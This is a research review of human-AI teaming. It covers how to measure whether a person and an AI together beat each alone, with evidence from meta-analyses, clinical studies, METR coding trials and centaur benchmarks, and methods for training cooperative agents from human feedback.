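The utility of a single decision is the joint return $J(\pi_H,\pi_A)$ of a one-step game. The AI's policy produces a label and a confidence, the person's policy is the choice between accepting and solving, and the payoff table supplies the reward. If no decision affects the next case or the person's later behaviour, making the best decision in each case also maximises the team's total utility over a series of cases. Overcooked doesn't meet this condition, because moving an onion changes what both cooks can do next.

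In a single decision with calibrated confidence, a person who follows the acceptance rule can't lose by having an adviser, because solving alone is always an option. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that this protection disappears over several decisions if the person follows only some of the advice. They suppose that the person follows each recommendation with probability $\theta$ and otherwise falls back on habit:

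$$\pi_{\text{eff}}=\theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}}+(1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}$$

Imagine a doctor whose usual treatment works well. An algorithm recommends a new treatment that is slightly better, as long as the doctor also follows the next recommendation on how to continue it. The doctor's habits don't cover the new treatment, and falling back on them at that point leads to a lasting bad outcome. With the rewards in Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's example and a discount factor of 0.5, the return is

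$$R(\theta)=0.5+\theta(\theta-0.95)$$

The doctor earns 0.5 without advice, 0.55 by always following it, 0.455 by following it 90% of the time, and 0.275 by following it half the time. The advice helps only if the doctor follows it more than 95% of the time. Otherwise, the algorithm should recommend the usual treatment. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any adherence rate $\theta$ strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which ignoring partial adherence causes an arbitrarily large loss.

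The person may also learn from one case to the next. In an example from *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025), an algorithm chooses which of three tests a doctor will see. The doctor greatly overestimates the importance of the most informative test, so for a single patient, leaving it out reduces the doctor's squared error from 0.2525 to 0.0925, the lowest possible. But if the doctor learns how to read a test after using it once, the error from the second patient on is zero with all three tests and 0.09 without the most informative one. By the third patient, showing all three tests has produced less total error.

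Noti and colleagues prove that the algorithm's best strategy is to show the same set of tests every time if the test results are independent. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (Guan, Raman and Fang, 2026) shows that this strategy can fail arbitrarily badly when the results are correlated. In that case, the best algorithm starts with a variety of tests, so that the doctor can learn what each one contributes, and then settles on a fixed set.

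## Comparing the team with the person alone and the AI alone

The best team in Amin and colleagues' simulation was less accurate than its AI alone, so anyone who cared only about accuracy would have used the AI by itself. To notice this, researchers have to measure how the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together perform on the same task.

### Two baselines

Let $T$ be the team's result on a task, $Y_H$ the person's result alone and $Y_A$ the AI's result alone. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, define the team's average gain over each baseline as

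$$\Delta_H=\mathbb{E}[T-Y_H],\qquad \Delta_A=\mathbb{E}[T-Y_A]$$

If $\Delta_H$ is positive, the AI helps the person. If $\Delta_A$ is positive, the person adds something to what the AI can do alone. Complementarity means that both are positive, and Khosravi and Huo would keep the team only in that case.

A positive $\Delta_H$ is easy to get. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that many studies got one by giving people an AI more accurate than they were, so people could improve just by accepting every answer. That leaves open why a person should be involved at all, unless there are legal or ethical reasons. Where a doctor must make the final diagnosis, for instance, the AI alone isn't an option, so $\Delta_H$ is the relevant comparison.

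### Experiments with all three results

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured the 370 comparisons in Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no complementarity on average.

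When people outperformed the AI, the team did better than both the person alone and the AI alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same interface for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time on each task. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and teams 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and teams 69%, which was worse than the AI alone.

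The hotel task did leave room for complementarity. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's, at least one of them would have been right on about 88% of the reviews. But someone has to work out which one is right, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler reason may be that the person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. Someone who is better than the AI can always match the better baseline by ignoring its advice, but someone who is worse can match it only by always following that advice.

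Teams also did worse on tasks where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27) than on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The figure for creative tasks comes from only 34 comparisons, and its confidence interval includes zero. Only three experiments divided the work beforehand so that the AI did only the parts it was better at. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but there was far too little data to rule out chance.

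These experiments are now old, and their design may have made teams look worse than they could be. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers that reported them. The typical study gave people 30 trials in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the 74 papers included a condition with feedback. Teams tended to beat the better of the person alone and the AI alone when people got both feedback and explanations from the AI (g = 0.30), but did clearly worse than that baseline when people got explanations without feedback (g = −0.31).

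This fits Li and Steyvers's experiment, in which people with immediate feedback learned to correct for an overconfident AI. But the positive figure comes from just 24 comparisons, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, so the studies that provided it may have differed from the rest in other ways.

More recent medical data show the same lack of complementarity. Khosravi and Huo re-analysed two studies, published in 2024 and 2025, in which clinicians judged the same cases with and without AI. Each judgment was a probability $p$ that the patient had the condition, scored as $1-(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the patient had it and 0 otherwise. The six settings contain 8,723 judgments. Standard errors are in brackets.

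| Setting | Gain over the clinician alone | Gain over the AI alone | Share of the AI's lead that clinicians gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, design 2, no patient history | +0.0056 (0.0026) | −0.0175 (0.0055) | 24% |
| Chest X-ray, design 2, with history | +0.0024 (0.0031) | −0.0143 (0.0063) | 14% |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, no history | +0.0185 (0.0073) | −0.0246 (0.0091) | 43% |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, with history | +0.0106 (0.0076) | −0.0157 (0.0073) | 40% |
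| Melanoma, AI support | +0.0836 (0.0107) | −0.0206 (0.0108) | 80% |
| Melanoma, AI with explanations | +0.0713 (0.0107) | −0.0328 (0.0108) | 68% |

In all six settings, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone and worse than the AI alone. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the clinicians' improvement with AI as a share of the gap between clinicians alone and the AI alone. The improvement closed most of that gap in the melanoma study and less than half of it in the X-ray study.

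The scoring may favour the AI somewhat, because it rewards well-judged probabilities, which doctors have little practice in stating. Some clinicians also saw the same case more than once, so their first judgment could have influenced their second.

Doctors and AI do complement each other when a formula combines their answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than medical professionals or AI alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes. Since the information needed for complementarity was available, much of the loss in the studies where the doctor made the final decision probably came from how doctors used the AI's answer.

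The way people receive the AI's output may affect how well the team does. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies in which teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other.

### Field trials that leave out the AI alone

Workplace experiments are more realistic, but the best-known ones measure only whether the AI helps. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues asked 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble to develop solutions to real product problems. They randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side.

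Individuals with AI produced work about as good as pairs without it. They also proposed more balanced solutions, whereas without AI, researchers leaned towards technical ideas and commercial staff towards commercial ones.

The experiment had four groups but none with the AI alone, so it can't show whether the professionals improved on what the AI would have proposed without them. Some indirect evidence suggests they could. The AI raised the quality of the ideas people started with but helped them less in choosing among those ideas, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that human judgment still has value at that stage.

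METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, has run trials of AI use in software development. In the first, from early 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

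METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February (METR, 2026). Returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% less to 9% more for returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for new ones.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Many developers declined to take part because they disliked working without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

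*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside re-analysis, supports this explanation. It estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, the kind they were most likely to withhold.

Like the Procter & Gamble experiment, METR's trials have no AI-alone condition. That mattered less when the tools mostly suggested code to a person who was typing. By late 2025, some developers were leaving an agent to work while they did something else. A trial that compares only people with and without AI can't measure how much the developer contributed to those tasks.

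### Making team results a standard benchmark

Most AI benchmarks measure the AI alone. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue for more use of "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task jointly. They want these evaluations to steer development towards helping people instead of replacing them, and to test directly for qualities, such as helpfulness, that require a user.

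Anyone designing such an evaluation has to decide who takes part and with what training, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how to score the result. On its project page, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarises the outcome as

$$Y=f_i(K,L)$$

where $Y$ is the performance of a team using model $i$, $K$ is the AI's computing budget and $L$ is the minutes of human time. The person alone scores $f_i(0,L)$ and the AI alone scores $f_i(K,0)$. The derivative $\partial f_i/\partial L$ is the value of one more minute of the person's time. This brings in a cost that $\Delta_A$ omits, since a person may improve on the AI by too little to justify the hour it takes.

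*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this kind for programming. Its tasks included vague requirements, diagrams or poorly documented old code, which were meant to defeat an AI working alone, and tedious work that would slow down an unaided person. Forty-five students and recent graduates each attempted two tasks alone and two with a coding assistant, with an hour per task. They solved 17 of 90 tasks alone and 28 of 90 with the assistant (p = .007). The AI alone solved three of 450 similar tasks.

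This is complementarity, but the choice of tasks almost guaranteed that the team would beat the AI alone. Luo and colleagues kept only types of task on which every leading model they checked succeeded at most 10% of the time. The increase from 17 to 28 is more informative.

*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models that perform best alone are also the best assistants. On seven work tasks, each model either did the task itself or wrote advice for a weaker model, which then did it. On five of the seven, the model that was best at doing the work was not the best adviser. On three tasks, the weaker model did better with no advice than with advice from any model. The worker and the judges were language models, so the experiment doesn't show that people would respond in the same way. Still, the results suggest that it is risky to choose an assistant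 by its solo score.

Kulveit and colleagues want developers to report team results alongside solo ones whenever they release a model. Their first group of measures covers the quality of the work, the time and resources it took, how stable performance is across conditions, and whether the solutions are new. The second covers the person, including their satisfaction, learning, mental effort, sense of control, and whether they rely on the AI when they should. The third covers how fluently the partners collaborate, measured by how much communication they need, how well they understand each other, and how they recover from mistakes.

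Since nobody could measure all this for every version of a model, they propose three tiers of testing. Quick tests of the AI alone would screen for basic ability. Simulated people would then help developers improve how a model collaborates. Only systems close to deployment, or fields with no baseline yet, would need tests with real participants.

As a first step, Kulveit and colleagues suggest a test on real GitHub issues, which are bug reports and requests that programmers post about shared code. The test would compare four conditions: the person alone, the AI alone, the two working at the same time, and the two working at different times, such as when a person later edits an AI's draft. Researchers would measure the number of issues resolved, the quality of the code, the time taken, and how often people were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions. Participants would also solve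 other problems without help before and after the session, so that researchers could see whether working with the AI had improved their own skill.

This design would measure both gains that complementarity requires, which neither METR nor Dell'Acqua and colleagues could do. It would also avoid one of METR's problems, because participants wouldn't choose which tasks to submit. People who dislike working without AI could still decline to take part.

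### Objections to team evaluation

People differ in skill, motivation and strategy, so a team's score depends on who took part, and another laboratory may get a different score for the same AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers can have each person work under several conditions, describe their participants properly, and treat the AI's ability to adapt to different people as part of what they are testing. They consider it especially important to measure how good participants already are at working with AI.

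Differences between tasks are harder to deal with. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted the teams in 53 papers into five types and doubt that findings carry over between types. Kulveit and colleagues would choose measures to suit the kind of collaboration, such as the quality of overrides when an AI gives advice and the rate of detected errors when a person supervises it. This makes each evaluation more relevant but gives up the single ranking that makes ordinary benchmarks convenient.

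Team results also go out of date quickly. METR's February 2026 figures describe tools from late 2025. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that better agents may soon solve their tasks without help, but say that repeating the test would show how that boundary moves. This works only if researchers can recreate the original conditions. When METR tried to, many developers no longer accepted those conditions.

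If agents keep improving, the person's contribution may disappear, and a team benchmark would then measure an arrangement that nobody should use. The evidence strengthens this objection, because people lowered the result once the AI was better than they were, both in Vaccaro and colleagues' data and in all six clinical settings.

One reply is that the person's shrinking contribution is itself worth measuring. The essay *Cyborg evals* suggests plotting an AI's performance in a field over time, both alone and with a person. The point where the two curves meet would forecast full automation of that field, which solo scores can't do. This is a good reason to run team evaluations, though it gives developers no reason to train for a high team score.

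Kulveit and colleagues give such a reason. They argue that how much a person contributes depends partly on what developers aim for, and that current benchmarks do little to reward an AI for asking questions, expressing doubt or teaching its user. They also point out that people remain involved with autonomous systems. For example, self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, and operators monitor the fleet. Team benchmarks would plausibly lead to better AI partners, since developers compete on the scores they publish. But this is a prediction, and even a better partner may not be enough to keep a person useful on a task that an AI can already do alone.

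The most practical objection to testing people together with an AI is that it is slow and expensive. Researchers need ethics approval and have to recruit, train and pay participants, while a test of the AI alone can run overnight. Luo and colleagues' experiment took up to about 150 hours of people's time to evaluate a single assistant. Kulveit and colleagues expect shared platforms and crowdsourcing to lower the cost, and they cite LMArena, a leaderboard based on volunteers' votes. However, voting for the better of two answers takes far less time than an hour of programming. Kulveit and colleagues also have some hope for simulated people, but only for early screening.

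### Which tasks to repeat

Researchers can also save money by measuring the baselines on only some of the tasks. Once an organisation is using a team, it sees the team's result on every task, but not how the person or the AI would have done alone. To find out, it has to repeat the task with one of them working alone, which Khosravi and Huo call a replay. A replay by a person may take hours of an engineer's or clinician's time.

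Their method, TEAM-DESIGN, begins with a small pilot set of tasks done in all three ways. The pilot data train a model to predict each baseline result from information about the task, such as how many software tests failed. Every later task then gets one probability of a replay by the person alone, $q_H$, and another of a replay by the AI alone, $q_A$. Chance decides which replays take place. For either baseline $j$, the estimated gain on one task is

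$$\psi_j=T-\tilde m_j-\frac{R_j}{q_j}\,(Y_j-\tilde m_j)$$

where $\tilde m_j$ is the predicted baseline result, and $R_j$ is 1 if the replay took place and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose the team solved a task ($T=1$), the model predicts a 0.6 chance that the person would have solved it alone, and the probability of a replay is 0.2. Without a replay, the estimated gain is 0.4. If there is a replay and the person fails, the estimate is $0.4+5\times0.6=3.4$, although the true gain on a single task can't exceed 1. For a person who would fail alone, the average estimate is $0.8\times0.4+0.2\times3.4=1$, which is exactly the true gain. The estimate is correct on average however bad the predictions are, though poor predictions make it noisier.

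Khosravi and Huo prove that, to settle the decision with as few tasks as possible, the replay probabilities should follow

$$q_j\ \propto\ \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_j\,s_j}{d_j^{\,2}\,c_j}}$$

within a fixed minimum and 1. Here $s_j$ is the expected squared error of the prediction for that task, $c_j$ is the cost of the replay, and $d_j$ is how far the team's average gain lies above the required minimum. The weight $\lambda_j$ shifts money towards whichever baseline needs more evidence. In practice, the pilot supplies estimates of $s_j$ and $d_j$. Other things being equal, a replay that costs four times as much gets half the probability. The organisation keeps the team only if the lower confidence bounds of both gains clear the minimum.

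Neyman allocation, a standard alternative to TEAM-DESIGN, considers uncertainty and cost but not how close each gain is to the minimum. In simulations where the team was better than both baselines and one comparison was much harder to settle, TEAM-DESIGN detected the advantage 77.1% of the time, compared with 65.1% for Neyman allocation. When the two comparisons were equally hard, TEAM-DESIGN did worse, at 39.1% compared with 44.4%. When the team had no advantage over one baseline, TEAM-DESIGN wrongly declared complementarity less than 4% of the time.

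They also tried it on the X-ray data, after shifting the averages to make the decision close. With a fifth of the budget needed to replay everything, their method had a typical error of 0.0104 in the harder comparison, against 0.0157 for Neyman allocation. The gain they were estimating was only about 0.010, so even the better method left a great deal of uncertainty. The budget excludes the pilot, which requires doing every task three times.

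The calculation assumes that people carry out every replay selected at random. In METR's second trial, some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people skip the replays they expect to be most tedious, the true probabilities of a replay will differ from the recorded ones, which will bias the estimate of what a person can do alone.

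## Using human judgments as the reward for a teammate

The agents in Overcooked and similar games train on rewards that a program can compute, such as 20 points for each soup. Nobody can write a rule like that for much of what people want from a teammate. A driver may want another car to overtake on a particular side, and a player may want help without being pushed aside. RLHF avoids the need for a rule by using a model of people's judgments to reward the agent.

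In most uses of RLHF, the person judging only watches, whereas a person judging a teammate also plays with it. Playing makes the judgments harder to interpret and takes much more of the person's time. Siu and colleagues think direct human feedback during training is almost never practical, so they looked for measures that need no human interaction.

### From comparisons to a reward

Bhambri, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming*, start from the standard way of learning a reward from comparisons. A person sees two short clips of behaviour, $c_1$ and $c_0$, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each step a predicted reward $\hat r$, and the probability that the person prefers $c_1$ depends on the difference between the two totals:

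$$P(c_1\succ c_0)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(c_1)-\hat R(c_0))}},\qquad \hat R(c)=\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)$$

If the totals are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 makes it 73%, and a difference of 3 makes it 95%.

The agent first explores on its own to produce varied behaviour. At regular intervals, the program picks pairs of clips from the agent's past play and asks the person to choose one from each pair. It adjusts the reward model to make those choices more probable by minimising $-\log P$ for each choice. It then recalculates the rewards for all stored experience, and the agent continues training with the new rewards. Developers of chat assistants use comparisons in much the same way, with two answers in place of two clips.

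### When the judge also plays

In a team, the predicted reward at each step depends on both players' actions. Suppose a person prefers a clip in which the team served two soups to one in which it served one. The person may have made both soups while the agent stood still, in which case the choice raises the predicted reward for standing still. If the person had played the same way in both clips, their contribution would largely cancel out, and the choice would reflect what the agent did. But people rarely play the same way twice, partly because they respond to the agent.

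The behaviour a person wants from an agent also depends on how much they will adapt to it. An agent that leaves a bowl on the counter helps someone who will pick it up, but not someone who always fetches their own. Bhambri and colleagues define "human flexibility" by the number of policies the person is willing to follow, and access to the human policy as the share of training episodes in which the agent can find out what the person would do.

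The easiest case for the agent is a person who plays with it throughout training and always follows the same plan. But training can take millions of steps. At Overcooked's pace of about seven decisions a second, the person would have to play for about 40 hours to complete one million steps, not counting time spent comparing clips.

Bhambri and colleagues therefore simulated both the person's actions and choices. In one task, the simulated person moved a walking robot's right leg and the agent moved its left. Agents learned best when the person followed a single plan and they had full access to it. They did worse when the person switched between three plans from one episode to the next, and much worse without access to the person's plan. When access ended partway through training, performance dropped immediately.

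Part of that drop comes from replacing the missing human actions with random ones, which give the agent no information about its partner. The researchers suggest behaviour cloning as a better substitute. The simulated judge chose between clips using a reward that the researchers already had. The experiments therefore show how much an agent depends on knowing its partner's actions, but not whether real people can teach it their preferences.

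The researchers tested human flexibility with 20 people in a version of Overcooked. In one condition, participants chose their own actions and had to adapt to a helper agent. In the other, they followed a fixed plan. Everyone completed the task with the plan, in 46 seconds on average, compared with 93 seconds without it. When participants chose their own actions, only two of the six who adapted by taking a bowl from the passing station finished, while all ten who stuck to their own strategy and used their own bowl dispenser did.

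Bhambri and colleagues conclude that people find it much easier to follow a fixed policy than to adapt. However, the interface highlighted each step of the fixed plan in red, so participants following it had little to work out. The difference in mental demand was also modest: the average rating was 3.1 on a scale where 1 meant that adapting was more demanding and 4 meant no difference.

### Rewarding what the person gains

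In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked people about their goals instead of asking them to judge clips. They surveyed 30 experienced players of Honor of Kings, a battle game between two teams of five. A high MVP score (a rating of individual performance) got more votes than winning. Other popular goals were taking part in team fights, achieving highlights such as double kills, and collecting resources.

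The researchers wrote a reward for each of these four personal goals. They then retrained an existing agent, Wukong, which had originally trained to win. The simplest objective is a weighted sum:

$$J=\mathbb{E}\big[G+\alpha\,G^H\big]$$

Here $G$ is the discounted total of the game's ordinary rewards, $G^H$ is the discounted total of rewards for the person's goals, and $\alpha$ sets how much those goals count. An agent trained on this sum followed its simulated human partner around for entire games. This improved the partner's statistics, but the team won far less often.

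Gao and colleagues attribute this to a credit problem, in which the agent gets rewarded for things the person would have achieved anyway. Their solution is to estimate what the person would achieve with the original agent, $V^H_0(s)$, and measure the gain over that baseline:

$$\Delta(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[G^H\mid s,a\big]-V^H_0(s)$$

Suppose that, from some point in the game, the person would normally collect 5 points' worth of their goals. If the agent protects them and they collect 7, the gain is 2. If the agent tags along and they still collect 5, the gain is zero. The update to the agent's policy then uses

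$$A(s,a)+\alpha\big(\Delta(s,a)-\hat\Delta(s)\big)$$

where $A$ is how much better the action was than expected for the ordinary rewards, and $\hat\Delta(s)$ is the average of the positive gains in that state. The aim is to encourage only actions that help the person more than the original agent would have.

The baseline alone can't explain why this works better than the simple sum. In this kind of training, subtracting a number that depends only on the state leaves the average update unchanged, because it shifts the score of every available action equally. Both $V^H_0$ and $\hat\Delta$ depend only on the state. The improvement must therefore come from something else, such as the approximations used in training or the discarding of actions that produce no gain. Gao and colleagues describe discarding such actions, but their detailed pseudocode does so only when estimating $\hat\Delta$.

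During training, a model built by supervised learning took the person's place. Half of the training used all-agent teams, to preserve the agents' ability to win. The retrained agent then played with the 30 people from the survey, half in the top 1% of players and half in the top 30%. Each person played 20 matches with four agent teammates, without knowing which type they had.

| | Top 1%: Wukong | Top 1%: human gain | Top 30%: Wukong | Top 30%: human gain |
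|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation in team fights | 46% | 58% | 41% | 59% |
| Resources collected | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |

With the new agent, the less skilled group did better on all four personal goals than the top group did with Wukong. Participants also rated the new agent higher on gaming experience and overall, even though they won less often.

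It is hard to tell from these matches how much pursuing the person's goals lowers the win rate. If people played half their matches with each agent, every win rate in the table comes from 150 matches, and differences of four or five points could easily be chance. The agent also won slightly less often over 10,000 games with the simulated partner, so a small drop is likely. Gao and colleagues reduced the drop by having the agent pursue the person's goals only when it estimated that the team's prospects were above a threshold. Raising the threshold increased the win rate but made the agent help less.

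The same 30 people chose the goals and tested the agent, so other players may value it less. Each person also played as the only human on a team with four agents. It is less clear that agents that give up resources for one person would be good teammates if other people on the team wanted those resources too.

### Marking moments of progress

DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team collected human judgments on a much larger scale for *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its agents act in a simulated house with toys and furniture. One player, the setter, asks questions or gives instructions, such as "Build a tower with white objects". The other, the solver, answers the questions or carries out the instructions. The setter can ask for almost anything, so programmers can't write a reward for every request.

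The researchers trained the agent in five steps:

1. They trained a first agent by behaviour cloning on recordings of two people playing together.
2. People played as the setter with this agent, in episodes of five minutes.
3. Raters watched recordings and marked moments when the solver made progress or a mistake.
4. A reward model learned to predict these marks.
5. The agent continued training by reinforcement learning on the model's predictions, while still imitating people.

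Raters did not compare two episodes, because two open-ended episodes can differ in the room, the conversation and the tasks. They judged one episode against itself at different times. If the setter asked for a tissue roll in the bath, a rater might mark picking it up as progress and dropping it on the floor as a mistake. A positive mark between two moments means that the rater prefers the later one. The reward model fits a utility $U$ to these preferences, using the same formula as for clips, and the agent's reward is the change in utility from one step to the next:

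$$r_t=U(x_{t+1})-U(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is what the solver has seen and heard up to step $t$. These rewards add up to the change in utility over the whole episode, so repeatedly undoing and redoing a step doesn't raise the total.

The researchers collected 5.1 million marks on 364,690 five-minute episodes, or roughly 30,000 hours of play. They also made artificial mistakes for the reward model to learn from by matching a recording with the wrong instruction or swapping in an irrelevant reply.

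To test the agent, people gave it instructions live and then judged whether each interaction had succeeded. Its success rate was 89%, about 93% of the rate for people in the same role and significantly higher than the rate for the agent trained only by imitation. It also finished faster. In an automatic test of placing one object next to another, it succeeded about twice as often as the imitation agent.

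The researchers also trained an agent on rewards written by programmers for six simple tasks. It did well on those tasks but poorly on scenarios taken from people's own requests. This is good evidence that the human judgments supplied something the programmed rewards lacked.

Because live training would have taken too much of people's time, the agent practised with recordings of setters. The program recreated the room and replayed the setter's words and movements while the agent acted freely. A recorded setter can't respond to what the agent does, so the agent got little practice in conversation. If it asked which ball the setter meant, for example, it couldn't rely on getting an answer.

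The researchers also tried replacing the recordings with an artificial setter. Agents trained with it did equally well with people, but worse on a set of deliberately difficult requests.

Raters may also judge progress too locally. The agent may have to take apart a badly built tower to fix it, and a rater might mark that as a mistake. The researchers warn that their agent could learn to avoid such steps even when they are the only way to reach the goal.

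A reward model is also reliable only for behaviour similar to what its raters have seen, so people need to make new judgments as the agent improves. For tower building, the researchers collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, trained a new agent, then collected 66,000 more with it. The agent from the second round scored higher than people on this task.

### Copilots that learn from success and failure

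An early alternative was to leave the person in control and train an agent to correct their actions. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) trained a "copilot" for a person steering a simulated lunar lander. The person could see where to land, but the copilot had to infer this from the person's controls.

Its reward had two parts:

$$R=R_{\text{general}}+R_{\text{feedback}}$$

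The general part penalised outcomes that are bad wherever the person wants to land, such as tipping over. The feedback part came at the end of each flight and depended on whether the person had achieved their goal, so the copilot didn't need a list of possible goals. It could also train on the general part without a person and then adjust to an individual user.

A copilot that always took the best action might ignore the person, who would then lose any sense of what their controls did. Reddy and colleagues had it choose the action most similar to the person's among those that were good enough. An action counted as good enough if

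$$Q'(s,a)\ge(1-\alpha)\,Q'(s,a^*)$$

where $Q'$ is the action's expected return above that of the worst action, and $a^*$ is the best action. In this formula, $\alpha$ is the copilot's tolerance. At 0 it always takes the best action, and at 1 it accepts whatever the person does.

The team showed complementarity when the simulated pilot reacted slowly. It landed successfully 28.7% of the time, compared with 15% for the pilot alone and 2.6% for the copilot alone. In a study with 12 people, each person succeeded more often and crashed less often with the copilot than alone. These human-copilot teams also succeeded more often than the copilot alone, but they crashed more often than it did.

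The method also helped four people land a real drone with its camera pointing at a chosen object. The reward came from the experimenter, who pressed the button that recorded success, rather than from the pilots' own judgments. The study shows that a copilot can learn from a signal of success, but it doesn't test whether pilots judge their own flights reliably.

Later copilots use even less feedback. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (Schaff and Walter, 2020) describes one trained to change the person's actions as little as possible while satisfying constraints that apply whatever the goal is. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar copilot for people operating a robot arm remotely, which adds small corrections to their commands in delicate jobs such as threading a nut. It trained in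 simulation, with rewards for success, careful contact and good alignment.

Sha and colleagues built the simulated operator from less than five minutes of real operation. It finds commands recorded in situations similar to the current one and replays a short stretch of them, with some random variation. A copilot trained with a behaviour clone built from equally little data did much worse. In simulated nut threading, the replay-based operator made 16% of the possible progress alone, 81% with the copilot trained with it, and 2% with the copilot trained with the clone.

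In a study with 16 people, the copilot raised success rates and lowered the reported workload. But when a simulated near-expert operator inserted a peg with its help, progress fell from 99% to 93%. Sha and colleagues assume that people will operate the arm the same way once they have help. As with the clones in Overcooked, the simulated operator can't capture how people adapt.

Shared control can also start from a robot that already works by itself. In *SAPS* (2026), people steer a pretrained robot policy by adding their own commands. Experienced operators succeeded 92.6% to 97.4% of the time while giving input during only 10.8% to 30% of the task. With full manual control, the success rate was 98.8%. Performance did not fully explain which kind of control people preferred.

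### Human time and what the agent optimises

| Method | What people supply | What the agent optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-based teaming (Bhambri and colleagues) | Choices between clips, and their own play during training (both simulated so far) | The person's approval of how the team behaves |
| Human gain (Gao and colleagues) | A survey of 30 players, plus the data behind an existing human model | Winning and the person's own goals |
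| Interactive agents (Interactive Agents Team) | Roughly 30,000 hours of recorded play and 5.1 million marks | Raters' approval of the agent's progress |
| Copilot with feedback (Reddy and colleagues) | Each user's own flights, with one success signal per flight | Success at the user's task, and safe flying |
| Copilot with corrections (Sha and colleagues) | Under five minutes of recordings | Success at a known task, and careful contact |

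Five minutes of recordings is enough when a program can check the result, such as whether a peg is in a hole. The Interactive Agents Team needed so many marks because its agent had to handle requests that no program could check. Gao and colleagues avoided collecting so many by having people name their goals once and then writing the rewards themselves. They still needed 288 graphics processors running for about 52 hours.

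More recent work at DeepMind relies less on human judgments as a reward. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent built on the language model Gemini that follows instructions in many commercial video games. It learned first from human play and then by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program could check. For practice in unfamiliar games, Gemini models set the tasks and scored the attempts. People still judged recordings, but the researchers used those ratings to evaluate agents and calibrate reward models. The agent's success rate was about twice its predecessor's. This rate measures whether the agent completed tasks, not how well it worked with the person who gave the instructions.

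When people's preferences conflict with performance, somebody has to decide how much each should count. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a learned human reward to the environment's own reward and controls its strength with a single weight:

$$r_t=r_t^{\text{env}}+\lambda_H\,\hat r_t^H$$

For example, a person might prefer a slower, safer route, and a larger $\lambda_H$ makes the agent more likely to take it. The combined reward has the same form as the simple sum Gao and colleagues tried. But the agent here navigates alone, so the human reward can't include credit for a partner's actions. In a team it could, and choosing the right weight would not solve that problem.

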